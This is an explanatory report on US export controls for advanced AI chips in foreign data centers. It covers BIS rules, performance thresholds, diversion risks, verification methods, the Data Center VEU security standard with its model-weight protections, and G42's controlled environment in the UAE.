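# Securing export-controlled AI data centers: physical, cyber and access controls, and how regulators check them

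## What export controls require of those who hold advanced AI chips

Export controls are laws that restrict who abroad may receive certain goods, software and technical knowledge. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the processors that companies use to train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) models, mainly to keep those processors away from China. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the President regulates exports primarily through the Department of Commerce, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress (GAO, 2026). Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern "dual-use" goods, meaning commercial products that also have military uses.

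Export controls on advanced AI chips bind the data centers that hold them as well as the seller. A data center in Malaysia, for example, has to keep the chips where the seller sent them, prevent certain companies from owning or renting them, and be able to show US officials that it has done so. Engineers call it security-by-design when they build the required controls, and the evidence that they work, into a system from the start. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained its concern in May 2025 guidance, which said that advanced chips could help an adversary's military intelligence and its work on weapons of mass destruction, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

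### Export, reexport, transfer and deemed export

BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, defines each of these terms. If a company in Texas ships a hundred AI servers to a data center near Kuala Lumpur, that is an export, meaning a shipment or transmission out of the United States. If the Malaysian operator later sends forty of them to Jakarta, that is a reexport, a shipment from one foreign country to another. If it sells the other sixty to another firm in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer, a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country.

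Under the end-use half of that last definition, a transfer takes place if the owner puts the servers to a different use, even if they stay in the same racks. Goods that pass through Singapore on their way to China count as an export to China.

If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, BIS treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, even if nothing is shipped. Technology can be released through conversations, documents or the sight of equipment that reveals something controlled. BIS's *Deemed Exports* explains that the rule does not cover releases to US citizens, permanent residents or people with protected status, such as refugees. A similar release abroad is a "deemed reexport". For example, a Malaysian firm that shows controlled design files to a Chinese engineer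 in Kuala Lumpur makes a deemed reexport to China unless an exception applies.

Controls on technology are harder to apply to data center staff because "technology" here means information. An engineer who reads a chip's manufacturing data has received controlled technology, while a technician who swaps a power supply in a controlled server probably has not. Anyone who uses or shares login details or keys in a way that releases controlled technology needs the same authorization as for sending it. But the definition of "release" covers only technology and software, so it does not clearly include a foreign administrator merely running the machines. BIS has to fill that gap by other means, such as license conditions.

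### Why the duties outlast the sale

A chip exporter still has to think about a chip after selling it, because the EAR cover all items of US origin "wherever located". Many advanced chips are not of US origin in the ordinary sense, since contractors in Taiwan fabricate them, but BIS controls those through the foreign direct product rule. In the version in force in April 2026, a chip or server made abroad fell under the EAR, whatever its destination, if its performance put it in the controlled categories and its makers used either certain US technology or software or a plant that was itself a product of that technology or software.

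General Prohibition 10 is the provision most likely to apply to a company that does not consider itself an exporter. It forbids anyone to buy, finance, store, use or service a controlled item while knowing that someone has broken export rules, or is about to, in connection with it. A data center operator that knowingly uses smuggled servers can therefore break US law without having shipped anything. According to Morgan Lewis, the listed activities cover almost every stage in a chip's life, including disposal.

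"Knowing" includes being aware of a high probability, so a manager who sees warning signs and asks no questions may count as knowing. In July 2025 an exporter agreed to pay a $140 million penalty to settle with BIS over violations that rested on this definition. According to Morgan Lewis, it was the first such settlement. Other prohibitions don't require knowledge, so a seller who ships a listed chip to a forbidden destination without a license has broken the rule whatever it believed.

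### Which chips, and how BIS measures them

The EAR sort goods into numbered categories. Category 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers the computers and circuit boards that contain them. Related entries ending in ".z" cover products that BIS lists elsewhere but that contain such a chip. "Controlled chips" below means all of these. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17, 2023, put 3A090 in its present form, with paragraphs .a (the most powerful chips) and .b (the next tier).

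The main yardstick is total processing performance, or TPP. A technical note to 3A090 gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps (a × b + c, the basic arithmetic of neural networks) the chip can perform per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 follows the industry convention of counting the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed printed on a datasheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Multiplying by it gives a common scale for chips that process short numbers quickly and chips that process long numbers slowly.

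Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the large-server version of its H100, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a technique that skips zeros and doubles the nominal speed. BIS counts without sparsity, which halves the figure to 1,979, and multiplying by 8 bits gives a TPP of 15,832. The result is the same at 16 bits, where the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long. Paragraph .a begins at a TPP of 4,800 (lower for chips that pack their performance into a small area), so the H100's TPP is more than three times the threshold. The H200, which adds memory to much the same processor, has the same TPP. Both chips are below 21,000, the level under which a rule BIS published in the Federal Register (2026) in January opened case-by-case review of some sales to China.

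BIS adds up the TPP of all the chips in a data center to get its "aggregate TPP", which is about 15.8 million for a thousand H100s. In November 2026, BIS set a threshold of 12 million for renting out computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relayed TechCrunch's estimate that this meant about 750 H100s or H200s, which is close to the 758 calculated from the H100 figure above. Under the regulations as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026, a license applicant had to state the aggregate TPP and attach a purchase order, and BIS would generally license no more units than the order listed.

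### Whom the rules bar, and the guidance of May 31, 2026

A chip may need a license because of the country it is going to, the company that will receive it, or what the recipient will do with it. The most important country list is Country Group D:5, the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that China includes Hong Kong for export purposes. The EAR list Macau separately.

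The test for companies has caused more confusion. Since November 17, 2023, BIS has required a license to send controlled chips to any company that is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the company itself operates. Sending them to a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing group therefore requires a license, just as sending them to the parent would.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for the most advanced chips worldwide. The rule also moved the older headquarters requirement for those chips into a different section of the EAR. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but it did not remove the rule's text from the regulations. Exporters could reasonably ask whether the old requirement had lapsed along with the rule that moved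 it. GAO added to the confusion on May 12, 2026, when it decided that the announcement was a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. The practical effect of that decision was probably small, since GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*).

On May 31, BIS stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the license requirement still applied, and that its non-enforcement policy covered only shipments for companies without a headquarters or parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. On June 17, it added in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance covered servers and other products containing the chips as well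 as bare chips. A customer's address therefore tells a seller very little about whether a shipment needs a license. Crowell & Moring (2026) advised exporters to trace each customer's ultimate owners, wherever the customer does business.

The guidance allowed "bona fide operators" of data centers to continue using, storing, servicing or disposing of chips they already had "until further notice". BIS defined neither the phrase nor the period, as Rosenbaum and Levitt observe. It also cited no case in which it had enforced the requirement against a foreign subsidiary. The guidance is therefore good evidence of what BIS believed the law to be, but weak evidence of how strictly BIS had applied it. The requirement remained in place that year. When BIS formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule in November, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it described the license for such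 companies as an existing control.

### How a data center loses control of its chips

"Diversion" is the general term for controlled chips reaching a place, owner or use that BIS has not authorized. The failures that lead to it need different defenses.

| Failure | Physical controls | Cyber controls | Access controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone moves or resells the hardware | Guarded halls, locked racks, cameras, searches at the exit | Automatic inventory by serial number, with an alarm when a chip drops off the network | Two-person approval for any removal; a ban on resale in the contract |
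| A barred customer rents the chips remotely | Almost none that help | Usage records for each account; limits on how much one customer can use | Know-your-customer (KYC) checks on owners and parent companies, repeated over time |
| A barred person gains physical or administrative access | Badges, escorts for visitors, separate cages | Strong login checks, a separate network for administrators, recorded sessions | Staff screening, narrow permissions, prompt removal of leavers |

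Besides being stolen from a working data center, chips can be diverted through one that never existed, and much of BIS's May 2025 advice deals with that possibility. BIS told sellers to be suspicious when they cannot learn the installation address, or when a buyer cannot confirm that its data center has the power, cooling and floor space to run the hardware. It listed eleven such red flags and seven checks for sellers. One check is to find out whether a site can run more than 10 megawatts of advanced servers, since large sites deserve a closer look.

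Remote rental is different because the chips do not move, and guards and locked racks cannot stop a customer who never visits the building. In the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A good part of the demand came from Chinese companies that could not buy the chips but appeared free to rent them. BIS had advised that supplying computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recalls. An express rule has required a license for renting to Chinese and other D:5 groups above a set volume only since November 19, 2026, and it also covers chips installed earlier. Before then, operators ran KYC checks on renters either because a license required it or as a precaution. In May 2025, BIS warned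 that foreign firms training models for D:5 companies with possible weapons or military-intelligence uses might be added to the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that need special licenses, even if they had broken no export rule, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports.

Administrative access is a greater risk than its treatment in the law suggests. Someone with full control of the servers can open an account for a barred customer, hide the usage and alter the inventory, which defeats the protections against the other failures. Yet under the definitions above, running a machine is not clearly an export. Requirements for administrative access have come mostly from standards and license terms, such as those of the Data Center Validated End User (VEU) program, under which approved data centers could receive chips without separate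 licenses.

### How a regulator finds out

BIS has several ways to find out whether a company is meeting its conditions, and they differ in who checks and who pays.

The cheapest check for the government is the company's own certification, in which an officer signs a statement that the conditions hold, because the company does the work and bears the cost. Applicants under the January 2026 rule on sales to China, for instance, must certify that the chips fall below the performance limits and that American customers will not face delays, and must supply supporting data. The value of a certification depends on the signer's honesty and the penalty for lying. Morgan Lewis warns data centers not to be reassured by such statements from their own customers, because a signed form does not cancel out other signs of trouble. It adds that some Chinese customers may be legally unable to acknowledge that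 US rules apply to them.

An outside assessor is a firm that examines a company's controls against a published list. The usual list is NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security and privacy controls. The best-known scheme is FedRAMP, which authorizes cloud services for federal agencies and relies on accredited third-party assessment organizations (3PAOs). The company being examined hires and pays the assessor, which gives the assessor a motive to keep its client happy. Accreditation is the main safeguard against this. The assessment also covers only the listed controls, so an assessor who confirms that administrators log in securely has not necessarily checked who owns the company's customers.

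The January 2026 rule calls for an independent laboratory to confirm the performance of chips bound for China. The applicant presumably pays for the test, since it needs the result to get the license. Testing can establish whether a chip's TPP is below 21,000 more reliably than any paperwork can, but it doesn't check the operator or show BIS where the chip goes next.

In an end-use check, government officials inspect a site or make inquiries there. The law lets BIS do this abroad, both before it grants a license and after the goods have shipped. The government pays for the check, but the company has to spend time hosting the officials. BIS officials must respect the host country's laws as far as possible, so in practice they need some cooperation from its government, and their small staff limits how many visits they can make. Inspectors can confirm on a visit that the servers are in the racks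 that day. To find out who was using them the month before, they need logs, which the operator may not have kept and which they may not know how to read.

The last method is an investigation, in which BIS agents, often with the Department of Justice, pursue a suspected violation. They can compel people to hand over information, so this is the only method on the list that does not depend on the company's cooperation. The government pays its own costs, and the company pays its lawyers and any penalty. Companies can reduce the penalties they risk by disclosing violations themselves, and the May 2026 guidance referred them to that procedure. But an investigation usually starts only after someone has noticed something wrong, and by then the chips may be gone.

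### Timeline, October 2022 to November 2026

- October 7, 2022: first controls on advanced chips, effective in stages, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).
- November 17, 2023: revised chip categories and the headquarters requirement.
- April 4, 2024: follow-up to the 2023 rules, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024).
- September 2024: Data Center VEU program.
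- December 5, 2024: BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).
- January 15, 2025: AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced.
- January 16, 2025: duties for chip foundries and packagers, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).
- May 2025: announcement that BIS will not enforce the Diffusion Rule; guidance on diversion.
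- September 30, 2025: Affiliates Rule, on companies tied to parties on US lists. BIS (2025) suspended it from November 10, 2025, to November 9, 2026.
- January 15, 2026: case-by-case review of some chip sales to China.
- May 31, 2026: guidance on foreign subsidiaries of D:5 and Macau companies.
- July 2026: rule on chip exports to the United Arab Emirates.
- November 19, 2026: remote-access rule, which also rescinds the Diffusion Rule and the Data Center VEU program.

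## The US security standard for trusted foreign data centers, 2024 to 2026

BIS opened the Data Center VEU program, its license-free route for approved data centers, in autumn 2024 and rewrote it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The rewrite added Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the EAR, a security standard with requirements ranging from a data center's shareholders to the disposal of its old chips. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and in November 2026 it rescinded both the rule and the program. The standard is still a good guide to what US officials thought a trustworthy foreign data center should look like, but it doesn't show how well such a data center would have performed.

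### How the program worked in 2024

On October 2, 2024, BIS extended its VEU program, which already covered companies in China and India, to data centers. BIS wrote in the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) that, despite the military risks, trusted operators could use advanced chips for research and development in some of the countries for which it required a license. It also wanted to cut paperwork, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. BIS would vet each operator once, up front, instead of reviewing each shipment.

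An operator, or an exporter acting for it, first sent BIS the information listed in the agency's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*. This included plans for cybersecurity, logging, staff screening and incident response, and details of any business with companies on the Entity List. In 2024 the operator also had to list its current and potential customers, unless a law or exceptional circumstances prevented it. Its government had to assure the United States that the operator would use the chips safely and securely. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State then reviewed the request and could ask for a visit before deciding. If the committee approved, BIS sent a letter naming the permitted goods and setting conditions based on the risk.

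BIS gave, as one example of a condition, a limit on the computing power that the operator could supply to companies from countries of concern. BIS could therefore use a VEU letter to restrict remote rental two years before it had a general rule on such rental, but only for operators that chose to apply.

After approval, the operator could use the chips only at its own facility in the authorized country, and could move them only to another of its approved sites there. BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* required the operator to report every January 15 and July 15 on its current inventory, the date each delivery arrived and who received it, how it was using the computing power, and what each customer was using. US officials could inspect the records on site. The reports covered both the movement of chips and their rental by barred customers, which few other controls of the time did.

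BIS asked applicants to describe their security but did not publish the requirements for it until January 2025. A company designing a data center before then could not know whether its walls, guards and login systems would satisfy the committee, and changing a building after construction is expensive.

### What the AI Diffusion Rule added

The Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three groups. Shipments to the United States' 18 closest partners would have been largely unrestricted, embargoed countries would have received almost nothing, and everyone else would have faced limits on quantity. The rule's other new measures included the first controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

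BIS also split the Data Center VEU program in two. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, a company from the United States or certain allied and partner countries could become a Universal VEU and build data centers anywhere except embargoed countries on a single approval. A company from any non-embargoed country could become a National VEU and build in specified places up to a specified size. National VEU applicants had to own their computing capacity, and their governments needed an arrangement with the US government, according to the export bulletin *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*.

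BIS capped where Universal VEUs could put their chips. An American company had to keep at least 50% of its advanced chips, measured by aggregate TPP, in the United States. It could place no more than 25% outside the group of closest partners, and no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the 7% allowance would probably amount to hundreds of thousands of chips. That implies companies with several million chips each, since 200,000 is 7% of about 2.9 million.

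Most of the rule had a compliance date of May 15, 2025, but BIS gave operators until January 15, 2026, to meet the main security requirements, in the paragraphs of Supplement No. 10 on baseline security, AI-specific cybersecurity and personnel. BIS announced on May 13, 2025, that it would not enforce the rule, so no operator ever had to meet those requirements. They were still in the text of the regulations in August 2026.

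### Ownership

The security requirements in BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* begin with who can influence the data center's operator. BIS borrowed the test for "foreign ownership, control, or influence" from the rules for American companies that hold classified contracts. For data centers, the concern was influence from Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Reviewers would also have considered the company's finances, counterintelligence worries about its managers and owners, and any record of passing on technology without permission.

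An operator had to report shares held by companies headquartered in those places, and loans from those companies. The exception covered only investments below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower, in companies whose shares traded mainly on an exchange in one of the closest partner countries. For a company worth $10 billion, the $1 million limit would have applied, so the operator would have had to report a stake of 0.01%. Investors acting together counted as one. BIS did not ban reportable stakes outright, but the reports gave reviewers a chance to ask about them.

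The operator also had to show that it did not depend on advanced chips or certain network equipment from companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. It could not have ties, including joint research, to the military or intelligence services that BIS restricts.

Share registers, loan agreements, board lists and supplier invoices are the natural evidence here. They are fairly easy to check in a country that publishes company ownership and much harder to check where a nominee can hold shares for someone else. An outside security assessor would also be poorly placed to judge them, because working out whether a director answers to a foreign government takes intelligence held mostly by governments. That may be why BIS left the ownership review to officials.

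### Buildings and guards

BIS required operators to follow only three sections of the US Defense Department's construction manual for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the secure rooms where officials handle classified intelligence, so they did not have to build a full SCIF. BIS also banned windows in the server core areas and required either round-the-clock guard patrols or a perimeter intrusion detection system (sensors around the site) with a 15-minute response time.

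An operator could use sensors instead of patrols, but one of the extra NIST controls in the standard required guards at chosen entrances around the clock. The operator also had to analyze in writing the threats, weak points, probability of an attack and its consequences, and plan layered defenses based on that analysis.

Compliance with these requirements is unusually easy to verify. An inspector can see that a server hall has no windows, and this will almost certainly still be true a week later. An assessor can test the 15-minute response by tripping a sensor and timing the guards. Patrols are harder to verify because an inspector sees only that day's patrols and has to rely on logs, badge records and camera footage for the rest of the year.

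A 15-minute response is probably adequate against outsiders, because an eight-chip H100 server weighs roughly 130 kilograms and a thief would struggle to unrack and carry away many in that time. Such a response does little about a manager who signs a false removal order, because nothing sets off the alarm. The tamper-detection mechanisms BIS requires would not catch that manager either, since the servers leave the building intact.

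The standard also required procedures to "prevent seizure of chips". A private company could probably do little if the host country's police came to take them, so assurances from the host government were the more realistic protection.

### FedRAMP High and nine further controls

The cyber requirements start from NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue that groups controls into families with two-letter codes, such as AC for access control and PE for physical and environmental protection. A number in brackets marks an enhancement, a stricter or more specific version of the basic control. FedRAMP selects a baseline from the catalogue for each level of risk. Its High baseline has about 400 controls and enhancements for systems whose failure could do severe or catastrophic harm.

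BIS asked for compliance "consistent with" FedRAMP High. A data center in Malaysia would have needed to meet the FedRAMP High requirements, but not to get an authorization from FedRAMP. BIS also added nine items from the NIST catalogue.

| Control | What the operator has to do | Evidence it yields |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(7), role-based access | Tie each person's permissions to a defined role, such as hardware technician | Role lists and system settings; a failed attempt to run an administrator's command from a technician's account |
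| AT-2(1), practical exercises | Train staff with simulated attacks, such as fake phishing emails | Dates of exercises and the share of staff who fell for them |
| CA-8(3), facility penetration testing | Have testers try to get past doors, guards and badge readers | The testers' report of where they got in |
| CM-7(4), unauthorized software | Keep a list of banned programs and block them | The list, and a failed attempt to run a banned program |
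| CM-11(2), software installation | Let only users with special privileges install software | A failed installation from an ordinary account |
| IR-4(14), security operations center | Maintain a team that watches for attacks and responds to them | Shift rosters and records of how the team handled alerts |
| PE-3(3), continuous guards | Post guards at chosen entrances at all hours | Guard rosters and entry logs |
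| PM-3, security resources | Include the cost of security in budgets and investment plans | Budget documents |
| PS-7, external personnel | Apply security rules to contractors' staff and require notice when one of them leaves | Contracts, and departure notices compared with the dates on which accounts closed |

Some of the nine controls add little. PS-7 is already in the High baseline. The baseline also includes a stricter alternative to CM-7(4) that allows only approved programs to run, so an operator that follows it has little use for CM-7(4)'s list of banned programs.

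The two physical controls, CA-8(3) and PE-3(3), matter more. FedRAMP exists to protect government information in cloud services, and someone who wants that information has little reason to steal a server. BIS also wanted to protect the hardware, so it made sense to have testers try to get into the building.

This difference in purpose affects all the cyber controls. FedRAMP High requires an operator to verify who is logging in, limit what that person can do and record it. A Chinese company that rents chips through a Singapore subsidiary and logs in with a hardware key could pass all of these controls, because the operator has authorized it. The logs would help an investigator who already suspected the subsidiary, but they would not identify the parent company on their own.

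### How an assessor would have checked the site

BIS required a 3PAO to attest in writing every year that the operator complied with the NIST requirements, and the operator had to make the attestation available to BIS. The 3PAO had to be recognized by FedRAMP and to have completed a High assessment of at least one cloud provider. This excluded inexperienced firms, but it also left operators far from the United States with fewer assessors to choose from.

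To begin a FedRAMP assessment, the operator draws a boundary around the system, lists its machines, software, staff roles and outside connections, and writes a security plan that explains how the system meets each control. The assessor then prepares a test plan. Under NIST's companion guide, assessors can examine documents and settings, interview staff, and test whether a control works.

To check that departing employees lose their access, for example, the assessor reads the policy, asks an administrator how the process works, and gets a list of everyone who left that year. It might pick 20 names and compare each person's departure date with the date their account closed. Three accounts that stayed open for a month would be a finding. Assessors also scan machines for known vulnerabilities and hire or supply testers who attack the system.

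Sampling works well for checking whether a process is sound, since a badly run process usually fails often enough for a small sample to show it. It works much less well for finding a few missing chips. Suppose a hall should hold 1,000 servers, but someone has replaced ten with empty cases. An assessor who opens 25 at random has about a 78% chance of missing all ten, and would have to open about 260 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Automatic inventory can cover every machine, but the result depends on software that the operator controls.

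The assessor then reports its findings, and the operator sets dates for fixing them. Under FedRAMP's normal practice, a provider can keep its authorization while it makes these fixes. After the first full assessment, FedRAMP assessors test a core group of controls every year and spread the rest over three years. BIS did not state in Supplement No. 10 whether an annual attestation would need a new full assessment or could follow that rotation. BIS was stricter about failures, and the operator had to notify it whenever a requirement was not met.

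An attestation of this kind is reasonable evidence that certain controls worked on certain machines when the assessor looked. The assessor cannot test what the operator left outside the boundary, such as a second hall kept off its plans or servers never entered in the inventory, and the paperwork would not reveal the omission. The method also depends on managers being honest, because the assessor gets its staff lists, logs and diagrams from them and cannot compel anyone to hand over what they leave out. Even an honest provider can satisfy its assessors while running part of its support in a way its customers would not expect, as Microsoft's use of foreign engineers on certified US government systems showed.

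### The six-month test for model weights

The most original part of the standard concerns model weights. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's safeguards and without paying for access. BIS created a new category, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It did not restrict weights that a developer had deliberately published.

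Operators had to keep controlled weights on devices that no other organization used. They also had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights and cap its outbound data rate at what its function required. If someone could still extract the weights in six months or less at that rate, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined application programming interface (API), such as one that accepts a question and returns an answer, and had to review and secure that API thoroughly.

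The cutoff follows from dividing the size of the weights by the length of six months:

cutoff rate = size of the weights ÷ time

A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte (10^12 bytes). Transferring it over six months, or about 15.8 million seconds, would require an average speed of about 63 kB/s. An ordinary one-gigabit office connection carries up to 125 MB/s, nearly 2,000 times as fast, and could move the whole model in a little over two hours.

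A public chatbot service would reach the 63 kB/s cutoff with about 320 simultaneous users, if each received 50 tokens per second. A token, the unit of text that a language model produces, takes about four bytes, so the cutoff is around 16,000 tokens per second. But a chatbot service already works through a narrow API, so the rule would have changed little for it beyond the review. The rule would mainly have affected fast, flexible connections such as administrators' consoles, backup links and the remote workspaces where engineers run their own code. Operators would have had to slow these connections drastically, replace them with something narrower, or cut off their access to the weights.

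Limits on the rate of outgoing data give assessors good evidence, because network equipment can count the bytes without anyone needing to know what they contain. An assessor could compare the counts with the approved rate and try to exceed the limit. Rate limits don't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, so they depend on searches and guards.

As written, the test has two weaknesses. BIS applied it to each interface separately, so ten interfaces that each sent out 60 kB/s would all have passed, although together they could leak a terabyte in about 19 days. A thief can also compress the weights. If the model still works well with each parameter stored in four bits instead of sixteen, the thief needs only 250 gigabytes, and the cutoff should fall to about 16 kB/s. The words "may be extracted" could cover that case, but BIS did not say which size to use.

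Universal and National VEUs also needed BIS's permission to train a 4E091 model outside the closest partner countries. They could fine-tune one (train it further for a particular purpose) without permission if this took no more than 25% of the operations used in the original training.

The US standard can be compared with the five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization. Each level is defined by the attacker that a system could probably withstand. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 2 stops professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 stops criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 should withstand the ordinary operations of the most capable state agencies, and level 5 should withstand their top-priority operations. RAND thought AI companies could not reach level 5 without help from national security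 agencies.

Supplement No. 10 lists measures but does not name a RAND security level. It probably comes closest to level 3, since it combines strong commercial security with an insider-threat program and tight limits on access to weights. It lacks measures that RAND associated with stronger protection, such as confidential computing, in which hardware keeps the weights encrypted even while a chip is using them. If so, the standard fell short of its purpose, because BIS wrote it mainly with China in mind, and Chinese state hackers are among the attackers that RAND put at levels 4 and 5.

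### Transit, disposal and staff

Chips are easier to steal from an airport warehouse than from a guarded server hall, so BIS made the operator responsible for them in transit. The operator and the chip supplier had to agree on a shipment security plan, use vetted carriers and record every handover. Staff had to inspect and count the goods on arrival and report any theft, loss or tampering to BIS within 30 days. The evidence consists of signed receipts, unbroken seals and serial numbers that match the supplier's list. It is strong because the supplier and the carrier hold copies, so an operator would have to persuade both to lie. However, 30 days is long enough to sell a stolen server and ship it to another country.

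BIS required a verifiable way to erase and dispose of old chips. A chip's TPP does not fall with age, so a five-year-old H100 that an operator no longer wants would still be useful to a barred buyer. The usual evidence of destruction is a certificate with a serial number, and its reliability depends on the firm that issues it.

The staff rules depended more on a person's past employers than on nationality. Anyone who wanted to enter a data center without an escort had to pass checks against US sanctions lists. BIS said operators should exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or a D:5 country such as China, or for a party on the Entity List. People who had worked for ordinary companies headquartered in those places, such as a Beijing software company, could be hired only after extra vetting of their remaining ties.

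These specific rules covered people who could enter the data center unescorted. For people with access only to its systems, BIS asked the operator to write a vetting plan and run an insider-threat program, but did not specify whom to exclude. The standard was therefore much less precise about remote administrators, who pose the greater risk, than about technicians on the floor.

Companies can easily produce screening results, and assessors can easily sample them. Employment histories are harder to check because a company outside China may have no practical way to confirm what an applicant did there, and the people BIS most wanted to keep out would have had the most reason to falsify their histories.

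### Counting the chips

Every February 1 and August 1, operators had to send BIS a count of their advanced chips at each facility, including chips they had bought, received, installed, moved, lost, damaged or resold. They also had to keep the records for five years and cooperate with audits.

If a site begins a reporting period with 8,000 chips, receives 2,000, scraps 150 and sends 50 to another approved site, it should end with 9,800. BIS can check the deliveries against the exporter's records and then send someone to inspect the racks. The entry for scrapped chips is the easiest to falsify. An operator could write off 150 working chips as failures and sell them, and BIS would have to ask for repair records or destruction certificates to find out. If a chip disappeared in early February, the loss might not appear in a report until August, unless the operator complied with its duty to notify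 BIS sooner.

BIS asked National VEU applicants, but not Universal ones, for a list of current and potential customers and an explanation of how they could show that chips had not left the approved country. In 2024, it had required the customer list from every applicant. BIS gave the example of showing chips' location by measuring how quickly they replied to messages from nearby secure servers. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within four milliseconds of the message being sent comes from a machine no more than 400 kilometers away.

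Dropping the customer list requirement for Universal VEUs was a concession that spared large companies from disclosing their clients, but it meant officials would initially know less about who rented from the operators with the most chips.

### Objections, and the case for the rule

Chipmakers objected mainly to the limits on how much they could sell and where. Nvidia and AMD argued that the restrictions could push countries toward Chinese technology, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the rule had signaled to 120 countries that they could not necessarily count on American AI. The European Commission complained that the rule reduced dozens of countries to second-tier status. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* notes that Iceland, Israel and much of the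 European Union were outside the group that could buy freely. The Commerce Department agreed with the critics and said the rule would have burdened companies and stifled innovation.

Some AI companies publicly supported the rule, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. The Biden administration said the rule would help most buyers, because low-risk orders would move faster and a trusted company could expand abroad without asking permission each time. It also said the caps would keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States. On that view, a company that met the security standard would gain lasting approval and avoid years of license applications.

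The standard would have cost some operators more than others. The largest American cloud companies already had services authorized at FedRAMP High, so they had the staff, documents and assessors. They would still have had to bring their foreign buildings up to the same level. A new operator in Southeast Asia would have had to hire guards, set up a security operations center, replace some of its network equipment and pay for an annual assessment before it received its first chip. The objections that ABC News reported were about caps and tiers. BIS could have dropped those and kept the security standard for operators that wanted approval, but it announced the end of the whole rule.

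Dropping the rule also removed a limit on renting out computing power. The rule controlled model weights and presumed that certain cloud services would lead to an unauthorized export of weights, which in effect restricted renting chips to Chinese companies for advanced training. *Throwing Away The Toaster* pointed out in 2025 that dropping the rule would reopen this rental loophole.

### Whether BIS approved anyone

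BIS may never have approved a data center under the program. The regulations required it to name approved operators in Supplement No. 7 to Part 748, so any approval should have been public, but neither BIS nor any operator is known to have announced one. The timing also makes an approval unlikely. The program opened in October 2024, and applicants had to involve their own governments before the committee would decide. Just over three months later, BIS changed the requirements, and four months after that it announced that it would not enforce the new version.

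In its remote-access rule of November 2026, BIS confirmed that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The remote-access rule also removed the Data Center VEU authorization and the 4E091 control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also reports the end of the VEU program, but wrongly describes it as part of the Diffusion Rule. BIS had created the program three months before that rule. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the Diffusion Rule's exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its rule on chips made abroad. It kept none of the security standard, and operators in countries where a license was required continued to apply for their chips case by case.

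## G42 and the United Arab Emirates: a controlled environment built for US approval

G42, the leading artificial intelligence company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), got American chips without any known approval under the Data Center VEU program. The Commerce Department first allowed exports to G42 under license in November 2025. In July 2026, BIS put the company on a short list of UAE recipients that could get controlled chips without a license. To win US approval, G42 had set up what it calls the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), a set of access rules, staff checks and records for the computing halls that hold the chips. G42 has publicly described the RTE several times, but nobody is known to have published an audit of it.

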